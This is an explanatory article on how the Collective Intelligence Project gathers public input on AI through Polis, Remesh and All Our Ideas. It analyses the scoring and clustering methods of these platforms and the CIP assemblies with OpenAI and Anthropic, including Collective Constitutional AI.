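# Polis, Remesh and All Our Ideas: how the Collective Intelligence Project gathers public input on AI

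## What the three platforms are for and how CIP has used them

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is a San Francisco non-profit that asks the public how companies and governments should build and govern artificial intelligence. Divya Siddarth, Saffron Huang and Jasmine Wang launched CIP with a whitepaper on new ways to govern technology. In it, CIP called national voting and representation "crude approximations of collective values" and proposed to work on "value elicitation", meaning methods for finding out and combining what a group believes and wants.

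CIP has gathered public input on AI through three online platforms. On All Our Ideas, participants see two statements side by side and pick one, and the platform uses their choices to rank the statements. On Polis, participants agree or disagree with one statement at a time. The software then groups people who voted alike and looks for statements that several groups accept. Remesh hosts moderated dialogues and uses a model to estimate the votes that participants didn't cast. All three collect short statements and votes, but they combine the votes differently, so the same opinions can produce different winning statements.

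### Alignment assemblies and Global Dialogues

CIP's first programme, alignment assemblies, ran in 2023 and 2024. An alignment assembly is CIP's name for a process that collects public input on a specific AI question for a named decision-maker. CIP explained the idea in an early essay, *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*. Only a few kinds of organisation have much power over the direction of AI: the laboratories, the firms that supply them with hardware and cloud computing, their investors, and policymakers. CIP wanted to bring public input directly to laboratories and policymakers within months rather than decades. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) give a similar reason for their work with the AI company Anthropic, which is that developers should not be the only people who decide how a language model behaves.

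CIP calls the decision-maker in such a process a committed audience, meaning an organisation that agrees in advance to consider and respond to the results, without promising to adopt them. CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) records that OpenAI agreed to join a roundtable with participants and to consider and respond to the report. This kind of commitment is modest, since a company can meet it in full with a meeting and a written answer. According to Democracy Technologies' *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley*, OpenAI's reply expressed support for research in line with the recommendations but set out no specific steps. Anthropic went further and trained an experimental model on principles from the public, though it did not release the model. CIP took no money from either company and kept editorial control.

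Through the second programme, Global Dialogues, CIP regularly asks people in many countries about AI. CIP launched it at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, after a pilot phase. Each round combines recurring questions, which let CIP track answers over time, with scenarios for participants to react to and questions from partner organisations. *Global Dialogues*, CIP's call for partners, ranks the ways of taking part by how much commitment they require, from submitting a question up to becoming a committed audience. An organisation can therefore submit a question without committing to respond to the answers, which was not the case in the assemblies with OpenAI and Anthropic.

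| Process | Date | Partner | Question | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit for Democracy pilot | March 2023 | Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister | What do global policymakers think about generative AI's impact on democracy? | Polis |
| Participatory Risk Prioritization | June 2023 | OpenAI | Which risks and harms of language models does the US public want to measure and mitigate? | All Our Ideas |
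| Taiwan assemblies | From mid-2023 | Ministry of Digital Affairs | How should the Ideathon (a hackathon for ideas) and government policy respond to generative AI? | Polis |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 2023 | Anthropic | What principles of behaviour does the public want AI to follow? | Polis |
| Creative Commons assembly | 2023 | Creative Commons | How should Creative Commons respond to the use of its licensed works in AI training? | |
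| Global Dialogues | Since February 2025 | Remesh; Prolific, which supplies participants | Changes from round to round | Remesh |

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) lists the questions for 2023 in *Alignment Assemblies* but names no platform there for the Creative Commons process. CIP's voting page for the Summit pilot, *Share your views on Generative AI*, names Polis. Tang says the assemblies began in March 2023. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) announced its partnership with CIP on 25 May, and Tang described a plan to use Polis in June and meet face to face in July. In *Democratizing AI*, the Taiwanese organisers confirm that they held the pilot at the Ideathon and describe an upgrade to a new version of Polis. Democracy Technologies, which interviewed Siddarth and Huang, reports that the Anthropic project used Polis.

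CIP has kept its Global Dialogues programme running. *Democracy and AI* (2025), CIP's review of the year, reports six dialogues in 2025 with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries, and lists Remesh among CIP's partners. In August 2026 CIP published the findings of Round 9, in which 1,103 people in 69 countries answered questions about AI in democratic decisions. CIP now also turns public input into tests for AI models. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, describes the dialogues as "ground truth for model evaluations". In late October 2026 CIP wrote up a test of how models handle free expression, with input from 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India.

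### The wiki survey

When a thousand people say what they think about AI in their own words, they bring up things the organiser did not expect, but their answers are slow to read and hard to count. Fixed answers are easy to count but cover only what the organiser thought of beforehand.

A closed question can miss answers that many people would give. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) cites an experiment in which researchers asked people what they valued in a job. When the question offered five answers, virtually everyone picked one of them. When people could answer freely, nearly 60% gave an answer that was not among the five. The researchers could not have learned this from the closed version alone.

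Salganik and Levy's remedy is the wiki survey, in which respondents write some of the answer options and later respondents judge them. An answer written in the "other" box on a questionnaire goes to the researcher, who may or may not use it, while an answer added to a wiki survey becomes an option that other people vote on. Three principles define the method.

A wiki survey is *greedy*, meaning it accepts as much or as little input as each person wants to give. In an ordinary questionnaire, stopping early is a problem, and an enthusiast can't continue past the last question. Salganik and Levy compare wiki surveys to Wikipedia, where most contributors make only a few edits but a small number make a great many. If Wikipedia allowed exactly ten edits per editor, it would lose about 95% of its edits.

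It is *collaborative*, because respondents can add options that the organiser did not foresee. It is also *adaptive*, because the software uses the votes so far to choose what to show next, so that each new vote yields as much information as possible. This matters more here than in an ordinary survey, since some people cast only a few votes and some options are newer than others.

Salganik and Levy built All Our Ideas to put the three principles into practice. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who developed Polis, argue that their platform also meets all three. Remesh fits the principles less closely. In *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*, Ovadya (2023) groups all three platforms in a wider class of systems where participants both vote and submit the items to vote on, and he does not require these systems to be greedy. A Global Dialogues session lasts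 15 to 60 minutes.

#### Seed statements and moderation

The organiser of a wiki survey enters some statements before it opens, called seed statements, so that the first participant has something to vote on. Small and colleagues note that seed statements also help to "set the tenor" of the conversation, which gives the organiser some influence over what people go on to write.

The organiser's share of the final list varies considerably. When the New York City Mayor's Office used All Our Ideas to collect proposals for a greener city, it started with 25 seeds, and 1,436 respondents added 464 ideas of their own over about four months. In the OpenAI assembly, by contrast, CIP wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the voting pool and participants wrote 44. CIP worded its seeds to match the kinds of test that a company could run on a model. Participants did not have to do this, and they wrote all five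 of the highest-ranked statements.

Organisers also exercise control through moderation. On All Our Ideas, the survey's creator approves each new idea before others see it. On Polis, the organiser can choose "strict" moderation, which holds each statement for approval. Otherwise statements appear at once and a moderator can remove them later. Most removals are probably uncontroversial. In a Taiwanese conversation about Uber, for example, moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Small and colleagues recommend light moderation because it saves participants' time, but they concede that moderation can introduce bias and that Polis depends on "benevolent moderators".

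CIP published its rules for moderating statements in the OpenAI assembly. It removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, and it rewrote some whose grammar was confusing. It also removed statements that it "could not action on", giving as an example a participant's view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. The rule makes some sense because CIP wanted advice on which risks to measure, and this statement offers none. But it also removed an opinion about AI, and the ranking cannot show how many of the 1,000 participants would have supported that opinion because they never had the chance to vote on it.

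#### The vote matrix

Polis stores the votes in a vote matrix, a table with one row for each participant and one column for each statement. It records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. An empty cell means the participant never saw the statement.

Most cells are empty, partly because of greediness, which lets people leave when they like, and partly because of collaborativeness, which lets them add statements at any time. A statement added on the fifth day cannot reach a person who left on the second unless that person comes back, so older statements collect more votes than newer ones. In New York, the 25 seeds made 300 possible pairs before residents added any ideas, and the average respondent gave about 22 responses.

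All Our Ideas has the further difficulty that a choice between two statements shows which one a person prefers but not how much they like either. Salganik and Levy use a statistical model to estimate a full table of people and statements from these choices. Polis fills an empty cell with the average vote on that statement, and Remesh predicts the missing vote. The published results on all three platforms therefore depend on both the votes participants cast and the method used to fill in the missing ones.

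### Whether voting on statements is deliberation

CIP calls its Global Dialogues deliberative, and Small and colleagues present Polis as a way of "scaling deliberation". Whether these descriptions fit depends on what one means by deliberation. In a citizens' assembly, participants receive educational material, hear from experts and stakeholders, and are paid to discuss the matter with each other under a neutral moderator. On All Our Ideas and Polis, participants cannot reply to each other. Someone who thinks a statement rests on a factual mistake can vote against it or write a different one, but cannot explain the objection to the statement's author.

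The Polis developers left out replies because reply threads make it easy for individuals to take a conversation off topic. The facilitators of vTaiwan, the public rule-making process where Polis had its first large test, also wanted to understand large groups without having to moderate nested forum threads. Scale also matters because, as Ovadya points out, a thousand people speaking one after another need days, and a million would need decades.

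Instead of replying to a statement, participants can submit an amended version. On the Summit for Democracy page, CIP advised anyone who almost agreed with a statement to rewrite it until they did agree, and then submit the new version. This can partly replace an argument by finding wording that more people accept. In the Uber conversation, opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they did not dispute that the taxi service could improve. However, no one had to answer an objection, and a person who voted on the first version may never have seen the second.

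The two wiki survey platforms also differ in how they show participants what others think. In All Our Ideas, Salganik and Levy put voting and results on separate screens so that respondents would not see others' opinions while voting and follow the crowd. Polis can show participants a live map of the opinion groups, because its developers hoped that seeing common ground would help break deadlocks. Small and colleagues say that no study has yet examined how the different displays affect behaviour. Only Polis's approach has much in common with deliberation, where people are supposed to influence each other.

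Ovadya thinks a single round of statements and votes will "only elicit gut opinions, not considered judgments". Further rounds help somewhat, for instance if people first name the biggest problem and then propose solutions. He would rather see such systems feed into a citizens' assembly than replace one. Taiwan planned its assemblies in a similar way, with an online stage before a face-to-face one, and Tang considers Polis most useful at the start, when nobody yet knows the range of opinion. The OpenAI assembly had a small element of this too, since six participants went on to the roundtable with the company. Democracy Technologies still found that the early assemblies fell short of the usual standards for deliberation, partly because they were held only online and their effect on decisions was unclear.

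CIP makes a bolder claim for Global Dialogues, saying they bring out "considered judgments after exposure to tradeoffs, disagreement, and collective reasoning". Participants do engage with other people's answers, unlike in an opinion poll. But the claim is about what happens to their views during a session, and CIP does not report in its 2025 review whether those views changed. Until it does, it seems safer to read the results of all three platforms as first reactions, collected in an unusually open way.

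### Two statements, X and Y

Suppose 100 people disagree about AI, with 90 in camp A and 10 in camp B. Each person either accepts or rejects each of two statements, X and Y.

| Camp | Members | Accept X | Accept Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 7 |

At least 50 of camp A's 90 members must accept both statements, since 80 accept one and 60 accept the other. Their acceptance does not show which statement they prefer. When all 100 people have to choose between the two, 71 choose X and 29 choose Y. People who accept both can choose their favourite, and people who reject both can choose the one they mind less.

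## All Our Ideas: ranking statements by pairwise choice

A survey on All Our Ideas asks a single question and shows two possible answers. When a participant picks one, a new pair appears. Participants can also submit their own answers at any point for the organiser to approve.

Anyone who can't choose can click "I can't decide". In the New York City survey, people did this in about one in ten responses (3,178 of 31,893). The site then discards that person's next vote. Salganik and Levy added this rule because they saw a respondent click "I can't decide" until a favourite idea came up and then vote for it. They accept that the rule probably discards some honest votes.

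Choosing between two statements makes people set priorities, which a city with a limited budget needs to know. People rating statements one by one can like all of them equally. Pairs also make cheating harder, because the site decides which two statements appear, and someone who wants to push one idea may have to vote many times before seeing it. Citizens Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the platform, calls such choices "remarkably hard to manipulate" on its page *All Our Ideas*. Salganik and Levy saw no sign of large-scale manipulation in their own two cases, but said that their safeguards could not stop every form of it. Their site had no login, and a session ended after ten idle minutes, so one person could count as several respondents.

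### How the site chooses the pairs

Salganik and Levy use a "catch-up" rule, which shows a pair more often if few people have voted on it. Drawing every pair with equal probability would be simpler, but the seeds would then collect far more votes than the statements participants add later, which may well be the most interesting ones. Under the catch-up rule, a pair with n votes gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), so a pair with no votes is ten times as likely to appear as a pair with nine. A cap of about 5% on any one pair's chance keeps the same two statements from appearing too often. Salganik and Levy chose these settings as a starting point and leave open which values would work best.

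Even with this rule, many pairs never receive a vote. New York's survey ended with 269 active ideas, which make 36,046 possible pairs, but it received fewer responses than that. A ranking therefore has to combine results from different pairs and different people.

### Two ways of scoring

A statement's score on All Our Ideas is the estimated chance, out of 100, that a randomly chosen respondent would pick it over another randomly chosen statement. Salganik and Levy give two ways to estimate this chance.

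The website shows scores in real time, so it needs a formula that takes no time to compute. If a statement has w wins and l losses, its quick score is

100(w + 1) / (w + l + 2)

This score is close to a winning percentage, pulled slightly towards 50. A new statement starts at 50, and each vote moves the score less as votes build up.

In the example with 100 people, X has 71 wins and 29 losses against Y. Its quick score is 100 × 72/102, or about 71, and Y's is 100 × 30/102, or about 29. Y scores badly even though 67 of the 100 people accept it, because most people like X better. Its score would be the same if everybody hated both but 71 still preferred X.

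Salganik and Levy name two flaws in the quick score. First, it ignores who cast the votes, so a person who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of a person who votes once. This is a serious flaw in a survey that lets people vote as many times as they want. Salganik and Levy's figures for New York imply that more than half of all responses came after the respondent's first ten. Second, the quick score ignores the strength of the opponents. Beating a popular statement counts for no more than beating an unpopular one, so a statement that faces weak opponents scores higher than it should.

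Their full model avoids both problems by estimating how much each respondent values each statement. If a respondent values one statement at a and another at b, the model puts the chance of picking the first at Φ(a − b). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference into a probability. Equal values give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 84%. The score of a statement i is then

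100 × the average of Φ(value of i − value of k)

taken over all respondents and all other statements k. Each respondent has the same weight in this average, however many votes they cast.

In each of Salganik and Levy's two cases, the model had to estimate about 375,000 of these values, and roughly nine in ten concerned a statement that the respondent had never voted on. To estimate those, the model assumes that people's values for a statement follow a bell curve around that statement's average. A frequent voter's estimates depend mostly on their own choices, but the fewer votes a person casts, the more the model relies on other people's choices.

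Salganik and Levy describe how this could go wrong. Suppose all vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans vote more often. If a person never saw the idea of more bike racks, the model would infer their opinion from a group with too many vegans and overestimate support for the idea. Salganik and Levy suspect that the model's weakest point is its assumption about how opinions are distributed across people. A single bell curve also seems a poor description of a population split into two camps.

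The full model took about 36 hours per survey on a fast desktop computer, so it couldn't run live. In both surveys, its scores correlated at about 0.95 with the quick scores. This suggests that the quick scores get the general order right, though two statements a point or two apart could still change places.

### New York City

The Mayor's Office opened its survey in October 2010, alongside a series of community meetings, to prepare an update of the city's sustainability plan. Respondents chose the better of two ideas for "a greener, greater New York City" and could submit their own. They submitted 464 ideas, and the office approved 244, rejecting those it found inappropriate or repetitive. This expanded the pool from 25 ideas to 269, and 8 of the 10 highest-scoring ideas came from respondents.

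On average, the respondents' ideas scored lower than the seed ideas. Salganik and Levy say the respondents' ideas still took many of the top places, and some of the bottom ones, because there were far more of them and their scores were more spread out. The number of respondents' ideas would nearly explain the top places on its own. They made up 91% of the final pool, so if the origin of an idea had made no difference, about nine of the top ten would have come from respondents.

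The more interesting gain was in content and wording. One popular idea, plugging ships into the electricity grid so that they would not idle in port, had not been on the office's list. An official thought this was because it cut across two policy areas, energy and freight. The top idea was to ban fracking, a method of drilling for oil and gas, in the watershed that supplies the city's drinking water, whereas the office would have written "protect the watershed".

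The participants were not a random sample of New Yorkers, so the figures describe only the people who took part. The Mayor's Office uploaded some ideas in bulk from paper notes taken at the community meetings, so not every "respondent" idea came from someone using the website.

### The OpenAI assembly

In June 2023 CIP used All Our Ideas for its assembly with OpenAI. It recruited a sample of 1,000 Americans that matched the census on age, gender, income and region, and told them that the results would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories. Over two weeks the participants compared endings for a sentence about AI safety that began "I want to make sure…".

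CIP wanted to influence evaluations, the tests developers run to find out what a model can do and what harm it might cause. OpenAI's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), a recorded talk with CIP's founders, explains why. Many other decisions depend on understanding the technology first. One evaluation can also be added to another, so people with conflicting values can each have their concern tested without first reaching a consensus. Members of the public can't be expected to design a test, so CIP asked them about their worries.

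The Collective Intelligence Project published the five highest and five lowest of the 136 statements with their "priority scores". The table shortens their wording:

| Rank | "I want to make sure…" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand AI models and don't over-rely on them | 67 |
| 2 | There is enough regulation for AI to be good for society | 66 |
| 3 | Controls check facts, detect hate speech and violence, and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
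| 4 | AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive ends, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
| 132–133 | People don't get too attached to chatbots | 37 |
| 132–133 | The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| 134 | AI models are dangerous and regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| 135 | AI is as free to speak as people are | 33 |
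| 136 | We drop regulations and let AI "run wild" | 20 |

CIP calculated the scores from wins and losses, which suggests that they are the website's quick scores and share their flaws. It gave no margins of error. As a rough guide, if CIP's participants voted as often as New York's, each statement came up about 320 times, and a score near 65 has a margin of error of about five points either way. The order of the top five therefore means very little, and some statements just below them may be equally popular. The gap between 67 and 20 is far too large to be due to chance. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) calls the result a "defensible ranking", which seems right for telling the top of the list from the bottom but too generous for the order within either group.

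CIP drew four findings from the ranking, and they are not equally well supported.

*People want regulation and reject the "Wild West".* A call for sufficient regulation ranked second, and the statement against regulation scored lowest by a wide margin, so participants clearly preferred some regulation to none. It is less clear how much they wanted. The comparison with nuclear weapons finished third from the bottom, but some people may have voted against it because they did not think AI models were dangerous. Participants could not vote for stopping AI altogether because CIP had removed the statement against "dabbling in AI".

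CIP concluded that people care more about good governance than about specific risks. It sorted the statements into 15 categories and compared their average scores, and oversight, understanding and governance scored highest. Governance had 32 statements, but oversight and understanding had only five each, and the lowest category, worries about overbearing rules, had three. With so few statements, one unusual score can move an average by several points. The categories also overlap, since their counts add up to 166, which is more than the number of statements. General statements may also have an advantage in a forced choice, because a person who fears hacking and a person who fears unemployment can both choose "sufficient regulations" over a risk that concerns neither of them.

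*People want to avoid overreliance on technology they do not understand.* This finding rests heavily on the top statement, which combines two concerns, and the votes can't show which one people had in mind. Related statements did worse. The category on how AI affects thinking skills, which had three statements, came twelfth of 15, and the statement on emotional attachment to chatbots scored 37. Most of the support for this finding comes from the roundtable.

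*People are worried about misuse.* Misuse was the highest category among the specific risks, with 19 statements, and the statements ranked third, fourth, fifth and eighth all concerned it. This finding is therefore better supported than the one on overreliance. But a statement about models spreading misinformation came eighth, while one about their use for disinformation came 35th. Most people would see little difference between the two, so the gap must come largely from wording or chance. Wording may also have affected a statement at the bottom of the table, about a model that "does just repeat" what its user agrees with, which seems to be missing a "not". If participants saw it in that form, its low score may well mean that they dislike flattery from a chatbot.

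All these scores also depend on which other statements were in the pool. If a statement Z that everyone likes less than X and Y is added, and all 100 people vote on every pair, Y's score rises from 29 to 64, although nobody has changed their mind about it. Adding statements can also change the order. Suppose that instead of Z, participants add two better-worded versions of X, which everyone prefers to the original but which do exactly as well as X against Y. X then loses to both new versions and falls to 24, while Y stays at 29 and overtakes it. CIP removed duplicates, which helps, but it wrote two thirds of the statements itself and so largely decided what each statement was compared with.

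That makes it more striking that participants wrote all of the top five. They supplied only 44 of the 136 statements, so volume cannot explain the result as it could in New York. If origin had made no difference, the chance of such a result would have been about 0.3%. Part of the explanation is probably that participants' statements varied more in appeal, since judging by their style, the two lowest statements also came from participants. Several of the top five also combine more than one concern, which gives people more than one reason to choose them. Or perhaps participants knew better than CIP how to express what people cared about.

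### The roundtable and OpenAI's response

CIP asked participants whether they would like to discuss the results with OpenAI. It spoke with each of the first few volunteers for 15 to 30 minutes and chose six. The six had a keen interest in AI, and CIP did not present them as a representative sample of the 1,000 participants.

Their comments make up most of the finding on overreliance. One, who used ChatGPT every day, said satellite navigation had left people unable to remember their way around, and feared that AI would weaken critical thinking in the same way. Another worried that governments would come to rely on AI for decisions and that people would lose control of their lives, even if the decisions were better. A third learned during the session that chatbots don't generally learn directly from their conversations, and wished such information were easier to find.

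CIP turned this public input into six recommendations. It asked companies to monitor the effects of models after release, develop tests for overreliance, show that they enforce their usage policies, share data on how people use their products, explain the technology better, and create more forums for public input. CIP had started with evaluations, but most of the recommendations go further because participants' main concerns did too. In the talk OpenAI hosted, Huang acknowledged that the recommendations are CIP's own interpretation of the public input and that people might not trust it. Her answer was to publish as much of the data as possible.

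In its written response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work it was already doing. Two years later it went further with its own survey, *Collective alignment* (2025), which compared the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI changed the document where some of those views differed from it. Comparing views with a written document gives a company specific text to amend, which a ranked list of worries does not.

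OpenAI said it had also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. CIP does not say in its report whether their votes entered the ranking. It describes the results as those of 1,000 representative Americans, which suggests that it left those votes out, but its founders also spoke of mixing representative and self-selected input in their work so far. This matters because, as the founders warned, people who already use a product may be the most enthusiastic about it. With the quick score, a few keen users could also have cast a large share of the votes.

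### The platform under Citizens Foundation

All Our Ideas began as a research project at Princeton University. Citizens Foundation, based in Iceland, has since taken over the open-source code and runs a new website for it. The foundation has also built wiki surveys into Your Priorities, its larger platform for public consultation.

Language models now have several roles in the process. All Our Ideas listed an integration with OpenAI's GPT-4 among the new features when it announced the move. The feature list on Your Priorities' *Betri Reykjavík* page includes automatic translation, grouping of similar ideas, and screening of each contribution for toxic language, with alerts to human moderators.

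A model can also write the statements. In August 2024, New Jersey's AI Task Force asked workers what effect generative AI would have on jobs in the state. According to Citizens Foundation's *From 2,200 Worker Voices to AI Policy* (2025), the team used language models to generate 96 statements, and more than 2,200 private-sector workers ranked them. AI agents then drafted 1,101 policy proposals in response to the workers' main concerns. Separate automated research produced another 1,451, and experts cut the combined list to 40.

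Human experts edited the 96 statements before the vote, according to the survey's start page, the New Jersey AI Task Force's *Over the next five years, what will be the biggest effect*. Its instructions told workers to vote on as many pairs as they liked but did not invite them to add statements. If workers had no other way to add them, the survey lacked participant submissions, which had produced most of the top ideas in New York and all of the top five in the OpenAI assembly.

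## Polis: grouping people by their votes and finding shared statements

Ranking statements by overall agreement can leave out the views of a large minority. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) gives the example of a conversation where 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% agree with another. A list of the most accepted statements then contains only the first set. Polis produces such a list, but it also shows which statements distinguish each opinion group and which ones the groups share.

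### From votes to a map

Polis starts from the vote matrix and fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agreed with a statement and 40 disagreed, everyone who never saw it gets a vote of +0.2. Polis also drops participants who cast fewer than seven votes, because their rows would be almost all averages and they would bunch together in the middle of the map. Small and colleagues call the number seven "somewhat arbitrary", but it can greatly affect how many participants remain. In the Taiwanese conversation about Uber, close to 2,000 people took part, but only 1,238 remained after this step and moderation.

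Polis then uses principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising a large table with a few numbers per row. It finds the mix of statements on which participants differ most. In the Uber conversation, this mix separated Uber's supporters from its opponents, and a person's horizontal position showed where they stood between the two. The method then finds a second mix, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. This gives each person a vertical position, and people who voted alike end up close together.

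The Uber map's two directions captured 22% and 6% of the variation in votes, so the map left out more than two thirds of it. Two people placed next to each other on the map could still disagree about quite a lot.

People who voted on few statements also land too close to the centre. Polis corrects for this by multiplying their distance from it by √(C/c), where C is the number of statements and c is the number the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc" and say it can overshoot early on, because Polis tends to show people the most divisive statements first.

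### From the map to opinion groups

Polis divides the map using k-means clustering. For a given number of groups, the method places one centre per group on the map and assigns each person to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members and repeats these two steps until the groups settle. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly. It switches to a new number only after that number has given the clearest separation four times in a row, so that the groups on the screen don't keep changing as votes come in.

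Polis always divides participants into at least two groups, even when they broadly agree with each other. The groups can also differ greatly in size. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025), which includes a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation, notes that k-means often creates uneven groups or excludes outliers. A few people with an unusual view may therefore end up in a larger group that doesn't share it.

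### The consensus score

To find bridging statements, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies these shares together. The estimate for one group is

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

and the product over all groups is the "group-aware consensus" score. With two groups, it is roughly the chance that a random member of one and a random member of the other would both agree. A pass counts as a vote without an agreement, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

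Suppose 100 people all vote on statements X and Y, and Polis has already divided them into groups A and B based on their votes on other statements.

| Statement | Camp A | Camp B | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 81/92 = 0.88 | 3/12 = 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Y | 61/92 = 0.66 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0.44 |

Y wins clearly, even though 82 people accept X and only 67 accept Y, and X won the forced choice by 71 to 29. Polis would probably still list X among the statements that set camp A apart, because members of camp A are about 3.5 times as likely to accept it as everyone else.

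The score gives each group equal weight, whatever its size. One more person accepting X in camp B would raise X's score by a third, while one more in camp A would raise it by about 1%. This protects a small group from being outvoted, which is the purpose of the score, but a handful of people in a small group can also decide which statement ranks first.

A high rank does not guarantee much support either. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) give an example about Remesh in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that also applies to Polis. One statement is supported by 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans, and another by 30% and 35%. Multiplying the two parties' support gives 0.08 for the first statement and about 0.11 for the second, so the second ranks higher even though most people in both parties don't support it. An organiser can avoid this by requiring a minimum score, but the right minimum depends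 on the number of groups. A statement that 80% of every group accepts scores 0.64 with two groups and only 0.33 with five.

### How Polis chooses the next statement

Polis draws each participant's next statement at random, but some statements have a much better chance than others. The weight of a statement is

[a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−n/5))]²

In this formula, a is the estimated share of voters who agree with the statement, p is the estimated share who pass, E measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map, and n is its number of votes. The last factor gives new statements more weight. It is 9 for a statement without votes, 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

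The formula rewards agreement but not disagreement. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) compares two statements that separate people equally well, one that everyone agreed with and one that everyone disagreed with. Polis is 121 times as likely to show the first after ten votes each, and 961 times as likely after 30. Early passes reduce a statement's chances of being shown even more. By the same formula, a statement whose first five voters all agree is about 1,300 times as likely to be shown as one whose first five voters all pass.

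Small and colleagues included the agreement term to help build consensus. It doesn't inflate the consensus score directly, because the score depends on the share of voters who agree, not their number. But a statement that gets little agreement at first receives few further votes, so its score stays imprecise and later participants have little chance to correct it. It is hard to say whether another rule would work better. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, treats the choice of the next statement as an open problem and finds "virtually no research" on which algorithms such platforms should use.

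### What happened in 119 conversations

Gelauff collected data from 271 Polis conversations and analysed 119 in detail, most of which had more than 100 participants. Polis reported two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations where Gelauff could establish the number of groups. Two is the smallest number Polis can choose, but facilitators and journalists often present the number of groups as a finding about the public.

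The number of groups depends partly on the order of events, because Polis starts from its previous result each time it updates the map. Gelauff recalculated the number from the final votes alone and got the same answer in 70 of 112 conversations, more groups in 33, and fewer in 9. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are better, and recommends that organisers do their own analysis after voting closes.

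Because of a bug, Polis gave every statement the same chance of being chosen from March 2025 to July 2026, instead of following its usual rule, which favors agreeable statements. Researchers might learn how much that preference matters by comparing this period with others. It is not yet clear how far the preference explains another of Gelauff's results, that about 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement.

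Most people vote on only a small share of the statements in a large conversation. The median participant voted on 15% of the available statements when organisers kept admitting new ones, and on 93% when they admitted few. In both cases people spent just under four minutes voting and cast about 30 votes, so the difference comes mainly from the number of statements.

These findings weaken any claim that a public "has two camps". They cast less doubt on the statements at the top of the consensus list. If 95% of all participants accept a statement, and every group contains at least a quarter of the participants, the score stays at about 0.8 or higher however Polis draws the groups. If support is uneven, a different division could raise or lower the score considerably. Gelauff did not recalculate the consensus scores, so nobody knows how often different groups would have changed the order.

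### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 CIP and Anthropic used Polis to write rules for a language model. Anthropic already trained its models with Constitutional AI, which relies on a written list of principles, or constitution. During training, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices shape the chatbot's behaviour. CIP saw this as a promising starting point for an alignment assembly, because the public can write principles in plain language.

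Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matching the population on age, gender, income and region. They invited only people who said they had recently both read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted too many nonsensical submissions. The filter probably excluded many people with little interest in AI. The researchers assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but having read about and discussed generative AI is a much stricter requirement than having heard of ChatGPT.

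The organisers entered 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements, so the average participant voted on about one in seven.

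Polis found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. These add up to more than the 1,002 participants, perhaps because Polis recognises people by a browser cookie and can count one person twice. The median consensus score was 0.70, which suggests broad agreement about how a chatbot should behave.

#### From statements to principles

Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted the two lists to be similar in length so that the training method would work equally well on both. The resulting cut-off score was 0.723, which neither X nor Y would have reached. A statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agrees with it.

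The cut-off was strict, but it fell just above the median, where many statements had similar scores. The average statement had at most about 140 votes, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. With so few votes, a score near the cut-off has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so chance probably decided whether many of the statements near it were included.

Two of the excluded statements opposed each other. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution has no principle on which should come first.

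The team then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final constitution had 75 principles, all with equal standing because Polis doesn't let people indicate how important a statement is to them. The team left the model to resolve any conflicts between principles.

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities. It also more often described behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's tended to list behaviour to avoid.

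#### The two models

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo points from human raters | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points from human raters | 0 | 22 |

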